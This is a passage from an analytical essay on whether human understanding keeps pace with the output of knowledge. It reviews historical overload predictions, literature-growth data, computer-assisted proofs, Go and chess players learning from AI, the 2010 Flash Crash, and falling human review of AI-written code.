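The organisers could draw a separate, larger sample of important theorems and set a threshold for it in advance. But they would need to identify important theorems without knowing which ones people can explain. Citations would be a poor guide, since mathematicians may avoid citing theorems they don't understand. A panel could instead rate each theorem's importance from its statement alone, before anyone studies the proof. The panel would miss theorems with dull statements whose proofs contain a valuable new method, so the organisers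 should still report the score for the random sample.

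## Earlier claims that knowledge had outgrown its readers

Several writers predicted that knowledge would outgrow its readers, long enough ago for us to see how their predictions turned out. In 1755 Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, used its article on encyclopedias to explain why the world needed one. In the translated passage in History of Information's *Diderot on Information Overload*, he predicts that books will multiply until it is almost as hard to learn something from them as to discover it from nature. Some scholars will then read little and do research they believe is new, while others, whom he calls day labourers, will search the books night and day for fragments worth keeping. Diderot thought this was already beginning, and he wanted to compile the encyclopedia before the task became too laborious for his contemporaries' grandsons.

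He imagined a future with a hundred or a thousand times as many books, and he was right about the growth. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) estimates how fast the scientific literature grew in each period since 1675. At those rates, it reached a hundred times its 1755 size by about 1865 and a thousand times by about 1920. He was also right about the day labourers, since people who write abstracts, review articles and textbooks do much of the work he described. They might dispute his view that such workers can't produce anything of their own.

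But Diderot's main conclusion was wrong for most purposes. A chemist can look up the boiling point of ethanol in seconds, and measuring it would take her much longer. Researchers do sometimes repeat old work because they never found the earlier paper, so one could test his prediction in any field by comparing the effort of finding a result with the effort of rediscovering it.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

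Unlike Diderot, who gave no date, the American historian Henry Adams gave two. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he borrowed an idea from the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose phase rule describes when a substance can exist as a solid, a liquid or a gas. Adams treated human thought as a current that passes suddenly from one phase to another, as water turns to steam.

The phase he felt surest about was the Mechanical Phase, which he dated from 1600, the time of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900. He then assumed a "law of squares", on which the average motion of thought in each phase is the square of its motion in the phase before. He took this to mean that each phase lasts for the square root of the time the previous one lasted. Working backwards, the Religious Phase before 1600 must have lasted 300² = 90,000 years. Working forwards, he got two more phases:

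Electric Phase: √300 ≈ 17.3 years, from 1900 to 1917

Ethereal Phase: √17.3 ≈ 4.2 years, from 1917 to 1921

The second of these would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams also tried extending the Mechanical Phase by a hundred years. The next two phases would then last √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years, which puts the limit at about 2025; his arithmetic is correct in both cases.

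The trouble is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase should last 60 months. Adams's rule gives a different end date for each unit:

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
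| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2205 |

His theory gives no reason to measure the phases in years. Adams stopped at the fourth phase, but his rule doesn't imply an end. Phases of about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years would follow the one of 4.2 years, and later phases would keep getting closer to one year without ever being shorter. Adams also allowed that a physicist might say the Mechanical Phase had closed in about 1870. In that case, thought reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he wrote.

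Adams's forecast that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921 is hard to judge because he left the meaning of that phrase open. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as a worm's change into a butterfly. He also believed that earlier societies had passed from one phase to the next without fully realising it. So neither stagnation nor a burst of discovery after 1921 would have counted against his forecast, even if nobody had noticed a change.

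If Adams meant that people would have no important new ideas after 1921, he was plainly wrong, since physicists worked out quantum mechanics a few years later. If he meant that they would think in terms of the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, he was also wrong, because most physicists had given it up by then. But he also wrote that thinking in terms of ether meant only pure mathematics and metaphysics, and a determined defender could say that quantum mechanics fits that description. Adams gave an exact date for an event that nobody could identify, so we can call particular readings of the forecast false but not the forecast itself. His later date, 2025, has the same problem. He reached it by adding a round hundred years for the sake of argument, which gives us little reason to connect it with progress in AI.

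Adams's remarks about comprehension are easier to assess. He wrote that the average man in 1850 could understand Humphry Davy or Charles Darwin, but "could not understand what Clerk Maxwell meant" about electricity and magnetism. The average person still can't, but universities now teach Maxwell's equations to undergraduates, and far more people understand them than in Maxwell's lifetime. Adams also complained that the electromagnetic ether was unintelligible, unlike the older ideas. Physicists eventually found that they could do without the ether, so at least some of his difficulty may have come from the idea and not from the limits of his mind.

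### Bush and the lost paper

Vannevar Bush, who coordinated about six thousand American scientists during the Second World War, thought that individual researchers had already fallen behind. In *As We May Think* (1945), he described investigators staggered by the conclusions of thousands of others, which they had no time to grasp, let alone remember. He suspected that even people who read constantly to keep up would shy away from a test of how much of the previous month's work they could produce on demand. Such a test would be the right kind of evidence, though it would be harsh and would measure memory more than understanding.

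Bush thought the problem was that people's methods of finding things were as old as square-rigged ships, not that they published too much for the range of their interests. His best-known remedy was the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books and records on microfilm and let the owner link related items together. Search engines and hyperlinks now do most of what he wanted, and more. They help people find papers but have done less to help them understand papers faster.

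Bush's example of the danger was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity went almost unnoticed from 1866 until 1900. Bush said that Mendel's paper did not reach the few people who could have understood and extended it, and that similar losses were happening everywhere as important work disappeared among the trivial. But Mendel wrote at length to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, who knew about the experiments and did not see their importance. The scientific literature was also small in 1866, about one eight-hundredth of its 2018 size by Bornmann and colleagues' growth rates. Scientists can neglect an important result even when there is relatively little to read, so a neglected result today is not by itself a sign of overload.

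### Lem's information barrier

The Polish novelist and essayist Stanisław Lem worried about the supply of scientists. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he compared science to a channel that carries information from nature to civilisation. The channel has a limited capacity, and a civilisation that wants to learn more has to widen it by adding scientists. Their discoveries raise new questions, which require still more scientists. Lem wrote that the number of scientists doubled every ten years, while the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty. At those rates, after thirty years eight times as many scientists would make only twice as many discoveries, so each would make a quarter as many as before.

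Lem used the terms "information barrier" and "megabyte bomb" for the point at which the world runs out of scientists. If their number kept growing at the existing pace, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Since that can't happen, growth would have to fall below its exponential rate, and Lem, writing in 1964, expected this between 1994 and 2034. A civilisation that failed to find a way round the barrier would have to abandon whole areas of research without knowing which of them would have mattered.

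He was half right. Growth in the number of scientists did slow. In its 2021 science report, UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in nine hundred. That was 13.7% more than four years earlier, a rate that doubles the number every twenty-two years instead of every ten. But Bornmann and colleagues find no matching slowdown in publications up to 2018.

Lem wrote that there were about 100,000 scientific journals, that the number doubled every fifteen years, and that it would reach a million by 2000. That growth rate would have produced only about 530,000. His starting figure was probably too high as well, perhaps because it included journals that had closed, since the publishers' association STM counted roughly 42,000 active peer-reviewed journals in 2018.

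Lem returned to the theme in *The Megabyte Bomb*, a late collection of essays. Sugiera (2015), in *After the megabyte bomb I*, reread it to ask why his work had lost some of its critical significance. Lem's argument about artificial scientists, however, has become more relevant. He thought an army of them would only postpone the crisis, because nobody could increase their number forever. He was thinking about making discoveries, but such an army could bring the crisis sooner for the people who have to understand those discoveries.

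### Toffler and ordinary people

*Future Shock* (1970), by the American journalist Alvin Toffler, opens with the prediction that millions of psychologically normal people will collide abruptly with the future in the three decades before the twenty-first century. Toffler argued that too much change in too short a time would disorient people and even make them ill, and that many would be unable to adapt unless society learned to control the pace. The book also popularized the phrase "information overload".

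The three decades in Toffler's prediction are over, and doctors do not diagnose future shock. This doesn't decisively refute him, because he never said how many people would have to break down or how to separate the effects of technical change from those of unemployment or loneliness. Part of his evidence came from a scale on which psychiatrists gave points for events such as divorce, bereavement and moving house. People with high scores were more likely to fall ill, but such events were happening long before computers. Most people also learned to use the technology of those decades, but that is the easiest way to follow progress and is little evidence of whether they could explain the technology.

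### How fast the literature has grown

Serious measurement of the scientific literature began with the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), he reported that the number of journals founded had grown about tenfold every fifty years since 1750, doubling about every fifteen years. Two years later he argued that this growth would have to level off, because otherwise there would eventually be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

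Bornmann and colleagues tested both ideas on a much larger scale. They combined four databases of publications, the longest of which goes back to 1665, and fitted curves to the running total of everything published up to each year. Where a database had no early records, they estimated the missing values from the others. A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.10% a year, but several exponential pieces fit much better:

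| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

They reject Price's S-curve, though less strongly for some fields than for others. In the physical and technical sciences, a single S-curve fits slightly better than a single exponential, but both fit far worse than the piecewise curve. They also concede that Price's idea is more plausible in the long run, since people and money are limited.

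Running totals can never fall, so they partly hide years in which people published less. Counting cited works by their year of publication, as Bornmann and Mutz (2014) did in an earlier paper with the same main title, causes other problems. In one of their estimates, the number of cited works grows by 9.35% a year from about 1928 to 2002, then falls by about a quarter each year because researchers had had less time to cite the newest work. Researchers have also forgotten much of the oldest work, which makes growth look too fast, so the figure of about 5% is probably the better guide.

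On these figures, the literature grew fastest between 1815 and 1881, so its growth has been roughly exponential, but the rate has not steadily risen. Steady exponential growth looks much the same to every generation. If the total doubles every fourteen years, half of everything ever published is less than fourteen years old at any point in the period. A scientist in 1880 could have said that half of all scientific work had appeared in the last thirteen years. This may help explain why intelligent people in different centuries each thought the rapid growth had just begun.

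The number of publications can overstate the number of results, because authors may divide one finding among several papers and many papers report nothing that anyone needs to learn. But the number of papers still matters to anyone who has to search through them. In *The strain on scientific publishing* (2024), the biologist Mark Hanson and three colleagues found that about 47% more articles were indexed in 2022 than in 2016, while the number of working scientists had grown much less, if at all. Each scientist therefore had more to read and review, even before AI systems could write a passable paper.

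### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones looked for the effects of this growth on researchers. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that inventors have to learn what others know before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study longer or learn a narrower part of it. If they specialize, they need partners who know the rest.

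Jones tested this with American patents, matching a large sample of inventors to their dates of birth, and found all three signs. Each decade, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years, the average team grew by about 17%, and the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6%. In fields where patents drew on more earlier work, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but to Jones's surprise, inventors were hardly any older at their first patent.

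In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he reported a similar delay among Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, whose average age when they did their most important work rose by about six years during the twentieth century, mainly because they started later.

Other causes could produce the same trends. Universities may keep students longer because they are cheap labour. Teams may grow because equipment costs more, because email makes collaboration easier, or because laboratories list more contributors as authors. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* notes that nobody is sure how larger teams affect the way a field develops. Still, Jones predicted several changes from one cause and found most of them, which is better evidence than a rise in age alone.

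Even if he is right, people have adjusted slowly. At 17% per decade, teams take about 44 years to double in size, while the literature doubles in about 14 years, so larger teams can't have kept each group's share of the literature constant. Most of the adjustment must have come from specialisation, better summaries and leaving things unread.

### When fields get too large

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) suggest that when papers appear faster than researchers can read them, researchers fall back on the famous papers they already know. They argue that new ideas then don't get enough sustained attention to replace old ones, and the field's main ideas stop changing.

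"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (2021) examined about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers rarely joined it by gradually gaining readers.

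The finding seems familiar to at least some scientists. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field connects it to a change in the culture of immunology and says papers are less accessible than they were fifty years ago. One person's memory is weak evidence, especially since old papers become easier to read once everyone has learned their ideas.

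Citations measure attention and credit, not understanding. A field's most-cited papers could stay the same because the field is stuck, or because those papers are the best foundation for later work. Fields also tend to grow as they age, so the effects of size and maturity are hard to separate. Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields score lower on an index of how far new work displaces the work it builds on. But Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) showed that this index falls as authors cite more references, even if nothing else changes. The evidence about concentrated citations is stronger because it doesn't depend on the index.

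Evans has since worked with Hao, Xu and others (2026) on a study of scientists' use of AI, covering 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% and scientists' engagement with one another fell by 22%. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in output. The narrower range of topics is consistent with researchers moving towards questions that already have plenty of data.

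### Individuals fell behind, and communities mostly did not

For a single reader, the prediction has come true by a wide margin. The literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018. If a biologist in 1952 had time to read one in every thousand existing publications, a biologist with the same reading time in 2018 could read one in 26,000.

Communities coped much better because their members divided the work. Price noticed that abstract journals, which summarize other papers, began to appear in about 1830, when there were some three hundred scientific journals, too many for anyone to read. Indexes and review articles did a similar job. Textbook writers left out most of the detail, and specialists learned the part they needed. People could then build on work they had never read in full. Aircraft flew and vaccines worked because the right people together understood enough of the parts.

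This is good but indirect evidence against a general breakdown. Nobody measured what share of results specialists could explain in 1900 or 1950, so the share might have fallen without stopping useful work. Chu and Evans's findings suggest one way this could happen. Someone may understand each paper in a large field, even though the field as a whole takes up very few papers.

Until recently, humans wrote all the papers, and an author, or at least a team of authors, could normally explain why their result held. Authors were also readers, so when a field hired more people to produce results, it also gained more people who could understand them.

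A small change to the backlog model makes the difference clear. Suppose a field has N researchers. Each produces w results a year and can explain c results a year, including their own. If machines produce another M results, the share that people can explain, up to a maximum of 100%, is

cN / (wN + M)

When M is zero, N cancels out and the share is c/w, however large the field becomes. A hundred researchers who each produce one result and can explain two have capacity to spare, and so do ten thousand. But if machines add 1,000 results a year to the field of a hundred, the researchers can explain at most 200 of 1,100, or about 18%. To keep up, the field would need to grow to 1,000 researchers, and then keep growing in proportion to machine output.

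Abstracts and textbooks depended on someone having understood the result first, and with a machine's result there may be no such person. Specialisation works only if someone specialises in the relevant area, and machines may produce results in areas where no one does. The growth of human output also slowed at times, as it did from 1881 to 1952, a period of depressions and two world wars, whereas machine output depends mainly on the supply of computers and the money to run them.

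Adaptation could still succeed. Abstracts and indexes were once new inventions, and Diderot could not have predicted the search engine. If AI systems also taught people the results they find, *c* would rise, and if it rose from 2 to 11, the hundred researchers could explain all 1,100 results. We can't infer from the history of publishing whether *c* will rise that far, because until now readers have only had to keep up with human authors.

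## Machines that outran their users: proofs, games, markets and code

In 1976, computers at the University of Illinois finished checking nearly two thousand cases in a proof about colouring maps, and nobody has ever checked them all by hand. Machines have since outrun their users in board games, on stock exchanges and in at least one software company. Sometimes people could no longer check what the machines had done, and in other cases they could not foresee it, explain it or stop it in time.

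### Two proofs too long to read

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a shared border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie, a student in London, raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. So people can be wrong even about a short, readable proof.

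Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of 1976 supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. It then establishes two things:

1. This map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
2. If a map that needs five colours contains any arrangement on the list, some smaller map needs five colours too.

But no smaller map can need five colours, so the supposition must be false. Most people can follow this outline, but the list had nearly two thousand arrangements, and computers took more than a thousand hours to check them.

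The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from start to finish. Nobody had done this for the proof of the four-colour theorem, so he concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly on experimental evidence, the output of a reliable computer. He imagined Martian mathematicians who begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof because one of them, Simon, is so brilliant. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer took much the same form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

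In *Computer Proof* (1980), Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, and isn't part of what makes it a proof. He seems right, since an argument doesn't become invalid when it gets too long to read. But Tymoczko's Martians still wouldn't know *why* a theorem was true, because Simon never tells them.

People regained the ability to check the theorem only slowly, and only by using more computing. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a German student, found an error in the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and they later repaired it. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof, gave up, and wrote their own along the same lines, with 633 arrangements. In 2005, 29 years after the original proof was announced, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version in which the proof assistant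 Coq checked every step, including the computer calculations.

Nobody has found a short explanation of the four colour theorem since Appel and Haken proved it in 1976. Heawood's argument that *five* colours are enough takes about a page, and students learn it in a first course. Mathematicians can explain why Appel and Haken's method works, but their best explanation of why four colours are enough still includes a list of hundreds of cases.

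The Kepler conjecture has a similar history. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that equal balls can't be packed more densely than in the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges, which fill about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who spent years on it. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy, but the journal still published the paper in 2005.

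The referees' 99% was a judgement, since they had no record of similar proofs from which to calculate a frequency. Hales was not satisfied with it and started Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. It finished in August 2014, sixteen years after his announcement, and the final paper had 22 authors. One part of the check took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof.

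They also reorganised the proof to make it clearer, but it still depends on a very large computation. Not every packing problem needs one. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem for eight-dimensional balls in a paper of about twenty pages that specialists could read and explain, and within weeks she and four colleagues had extended the method to 24 dimensions. The method doesn't seem to give the exact answer in three dimensions, so the three-dimensional problem still has the longest proof, even though it looks the simplest.

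These are the best historical examples of verified results that have lacked a short explanation for decades. They are weaker evidence for the depth version of the comprehension prediction, because people devised both strategies and can teach them, and the machines did only routine work too long for anyone to repeat. By 2026, AI systems had begun to find whole arguments, so people may now have to work out the strategy as well.

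### Go players learned from the machine

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. People could not explain the move at first, but they could still check AlphaGo's play by its results, as players do with chess engines.

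A year later the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to an improved version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his verdict on a game people had played for thousands of years: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, a newer program that had learned only by playing itself won 89–11 against the version that had beaten him.

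Professional Go players quickly unlearned some of these habits. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of a game. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move the player made and after the move KataGo preferred. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the quality is 97.

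For 66 years, average quality hardly changed. After 2016 it rose sharply. Players also left known paths earlier in the game, as Shin and colleagues measured by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. They call this the novel move. From their regression one can work out how each kind of move changed, in percentage points of estimated winning chance:

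| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (the baseline) | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than their other moves. Afterwards, they were about 0.1 points worse. Both differences are small for a single move, but each player makes thirty moves in the part of the game that the study covers.

Tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that memorising the machine's moves was not the whole explanation for players' improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although memory is little help there because 99% of games have reached a sequence new to the database by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the machine's preferred line. When the researchers added 600,000 machine moves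 to the database as if they had come before 2016, so that copied moves would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorising whole sequences can't explain all of this. A player might still have picked up a rule of thumb from the machine, such as a preference for a certain corner move, and extended it to new positions without knowing why it works. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

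There is better evidence that access to the programs mattered. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and others in which quality of play stayed roughly level until a free Go program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its earlier level in less than two years, with younger players improving most. *Computers and chess masters* also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who could not use such programs, did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the timing of the wider improvement also suggests that access mattered. Everyone could replay AlphaGo's 2016 games against Lee, but this seems to have helped little until players could use a program to analyse positions of their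 own.

Style changed less than the excitement suggested. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, who looked at the first sixty moves, because Beheim concentrated on the first two. Beheim also gives an example of players following an authority long before AlphaGo. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a certain eighth move, and professionals soon stopped playing it even though it had a respectable record. Presumably some of them couldn't have said what was wrong with it.

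### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

A chess study came closer to testing whether people can learn ideas found only in a machine. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, taught itself chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found that many human chess concepts could be identified in its neural network, which gives people a starting point for learning the program's unfamiliar ones.

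Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's neural network for chess ideas that people lacked. They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept candidates that a weaker version of AlphaZero had not learned but could learn from examples, and that fitted positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from human games.

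Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint). Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
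|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be larger than chance usually produces, but by a much smaller margin.

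The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned merely to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less prone to this. The researchers had also selected concepts for being teachable, so the result is weak evidence about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

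In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The extra move is worthwhile because the advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king exposed, so AlphaZero can later give up its queen and still stand better. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained the purpose of the weakness it created. On new puzzles from the same concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

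So the grandmaster could explain a move after seeing it, which is often the easy part, but the concept behind it was harder to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting weaknesses to improve the position of the pieces, and admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. The grandmasters' improvement on new puzzles shows that they learned some of the concept, though no one could state it fully.

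### Twenty minutes on a stock exchange

Trading programs outran people in a different way, by acting before anyone could respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Some shares traded for one cent and others for $100,000.

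Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), gave the official account on 30 September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It traces the crash through four steps:

1. At 2:32 pm, a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.
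2. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them to one another. In fourteen seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.
3. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster, although few people actually wanted to buy.
4. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When it resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

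People could no longer predict or direct the market. They could see the prices, but nobody could work out what was happening and intervene in fourteen seconds. A rule that people had written earlier for such an occasion stopped the fall. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Regulators took 147 days to produce their explanation of the Flash Crash, and experts disputed it immediately. The exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts the fund sold were only about 1.3% of those traded that day. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program had sold too patiently to start a crash. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. But Eric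 Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin found it highly unlikely in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders had caused the crash, and thought the data were consistent with the regulators' original account.

The official account has held up fairly well, but establishing even that took years of argument over private trading records. Researchers can't rerun 6 May without the fund's order to see whether prices would still collapse.

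Regulators acted before they had an explanation. On 10 June, sixteen weeks before the report, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a single share if its price moved too far in five minutes. This restored some control, because a pause works whatever the cause of the fall.

Small events of this kind may be common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases in which a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within a second and a half. They found 18,520, or about fourteen per trading day. A chess grandmaster, they note, takes about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in trouble. The sizes of the price changes followed a different pattern in events shorter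 than about a second than in longer ones, which Johnson and colleagues interpreted as a change to trading among machines alone.

The speed is not in doubt, but price records don't show who was trading or why. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon studied similar events in *High frequency trading and mini flash crashes* (2012) and blamed most of them on a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the offers at one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. If they are right, the events were too fast for anyone to stop but easy enough to understand afterwards. Such events support the claim that people can't react to machines in time, which is very different from the claim that people can't comprehend them.

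### Code that fewer people read

Software most closely matches the speed version of the prediction, because programmers can usually understand any one piece of code if they have time to read it. To change a product, programmers submit a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read and discuss. If someone approves the change, they merge it into the product, and they can revert (undo) it if it causes trouble later.

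*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

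Only part of the increase came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase from AI, and they warn that even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it. They also checked whether developers had just split their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request had grown from 35 to 61 changed lines.

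Meanwhile, the company's total volume rose 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing it rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews went the other way, from about 19% to 84%. Applying these shares to an initial 1,000 pull requests gives a rough idea of the numbers:

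| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the share that received comments fell from more than a third to about a fifth. The number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. These data match the pattern in the backlog model and give some support to one of its assumptions, since the number of pull requests each person examined closely enough to comment on seems to have stayed fixed. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

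Review thinned out because there was much more code to review, not because reviewers were approving AI code unread. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found that AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review, and that after June 2025 they received about 9% more comments.

The usual measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start and 85% at the end, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it's poor evidence about whether developers understood the code, because people leave working code alone whether or not anyone knows how it works. He and colleagues add that reverts miss many defects and slow-growing problems, and that a merge is weaker evidence of quality when an automated system may have approved it.

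The review figures are imperfect evidence too. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say, or comment on a spelling mistake and skip the rest. The programmer who submitted the change may understand it even if the reviewer doesn't, though this is harder to assume when AI wrote the code. An examination on random pieces of the company's code, like the one proposed for number theory, would give better evidence.

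This company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its results are probably at the high end of what other organisations would see. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds a milder pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use throughout the period. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for most of it. In open-source software, which volunteers often write, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code received the least scrutiny, although one would expect reviewers to watch them most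 closely.

Developers are using AI to recover some of the understanding they have lost. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the explanations are good, these developers may understand more code than the review figures suggest. The survey didn't test whether they could later explain the code on their own.

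### Why checking recovered before explaining

Setting the cases side by side shows how differently checking and explaining fared.

| Case | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
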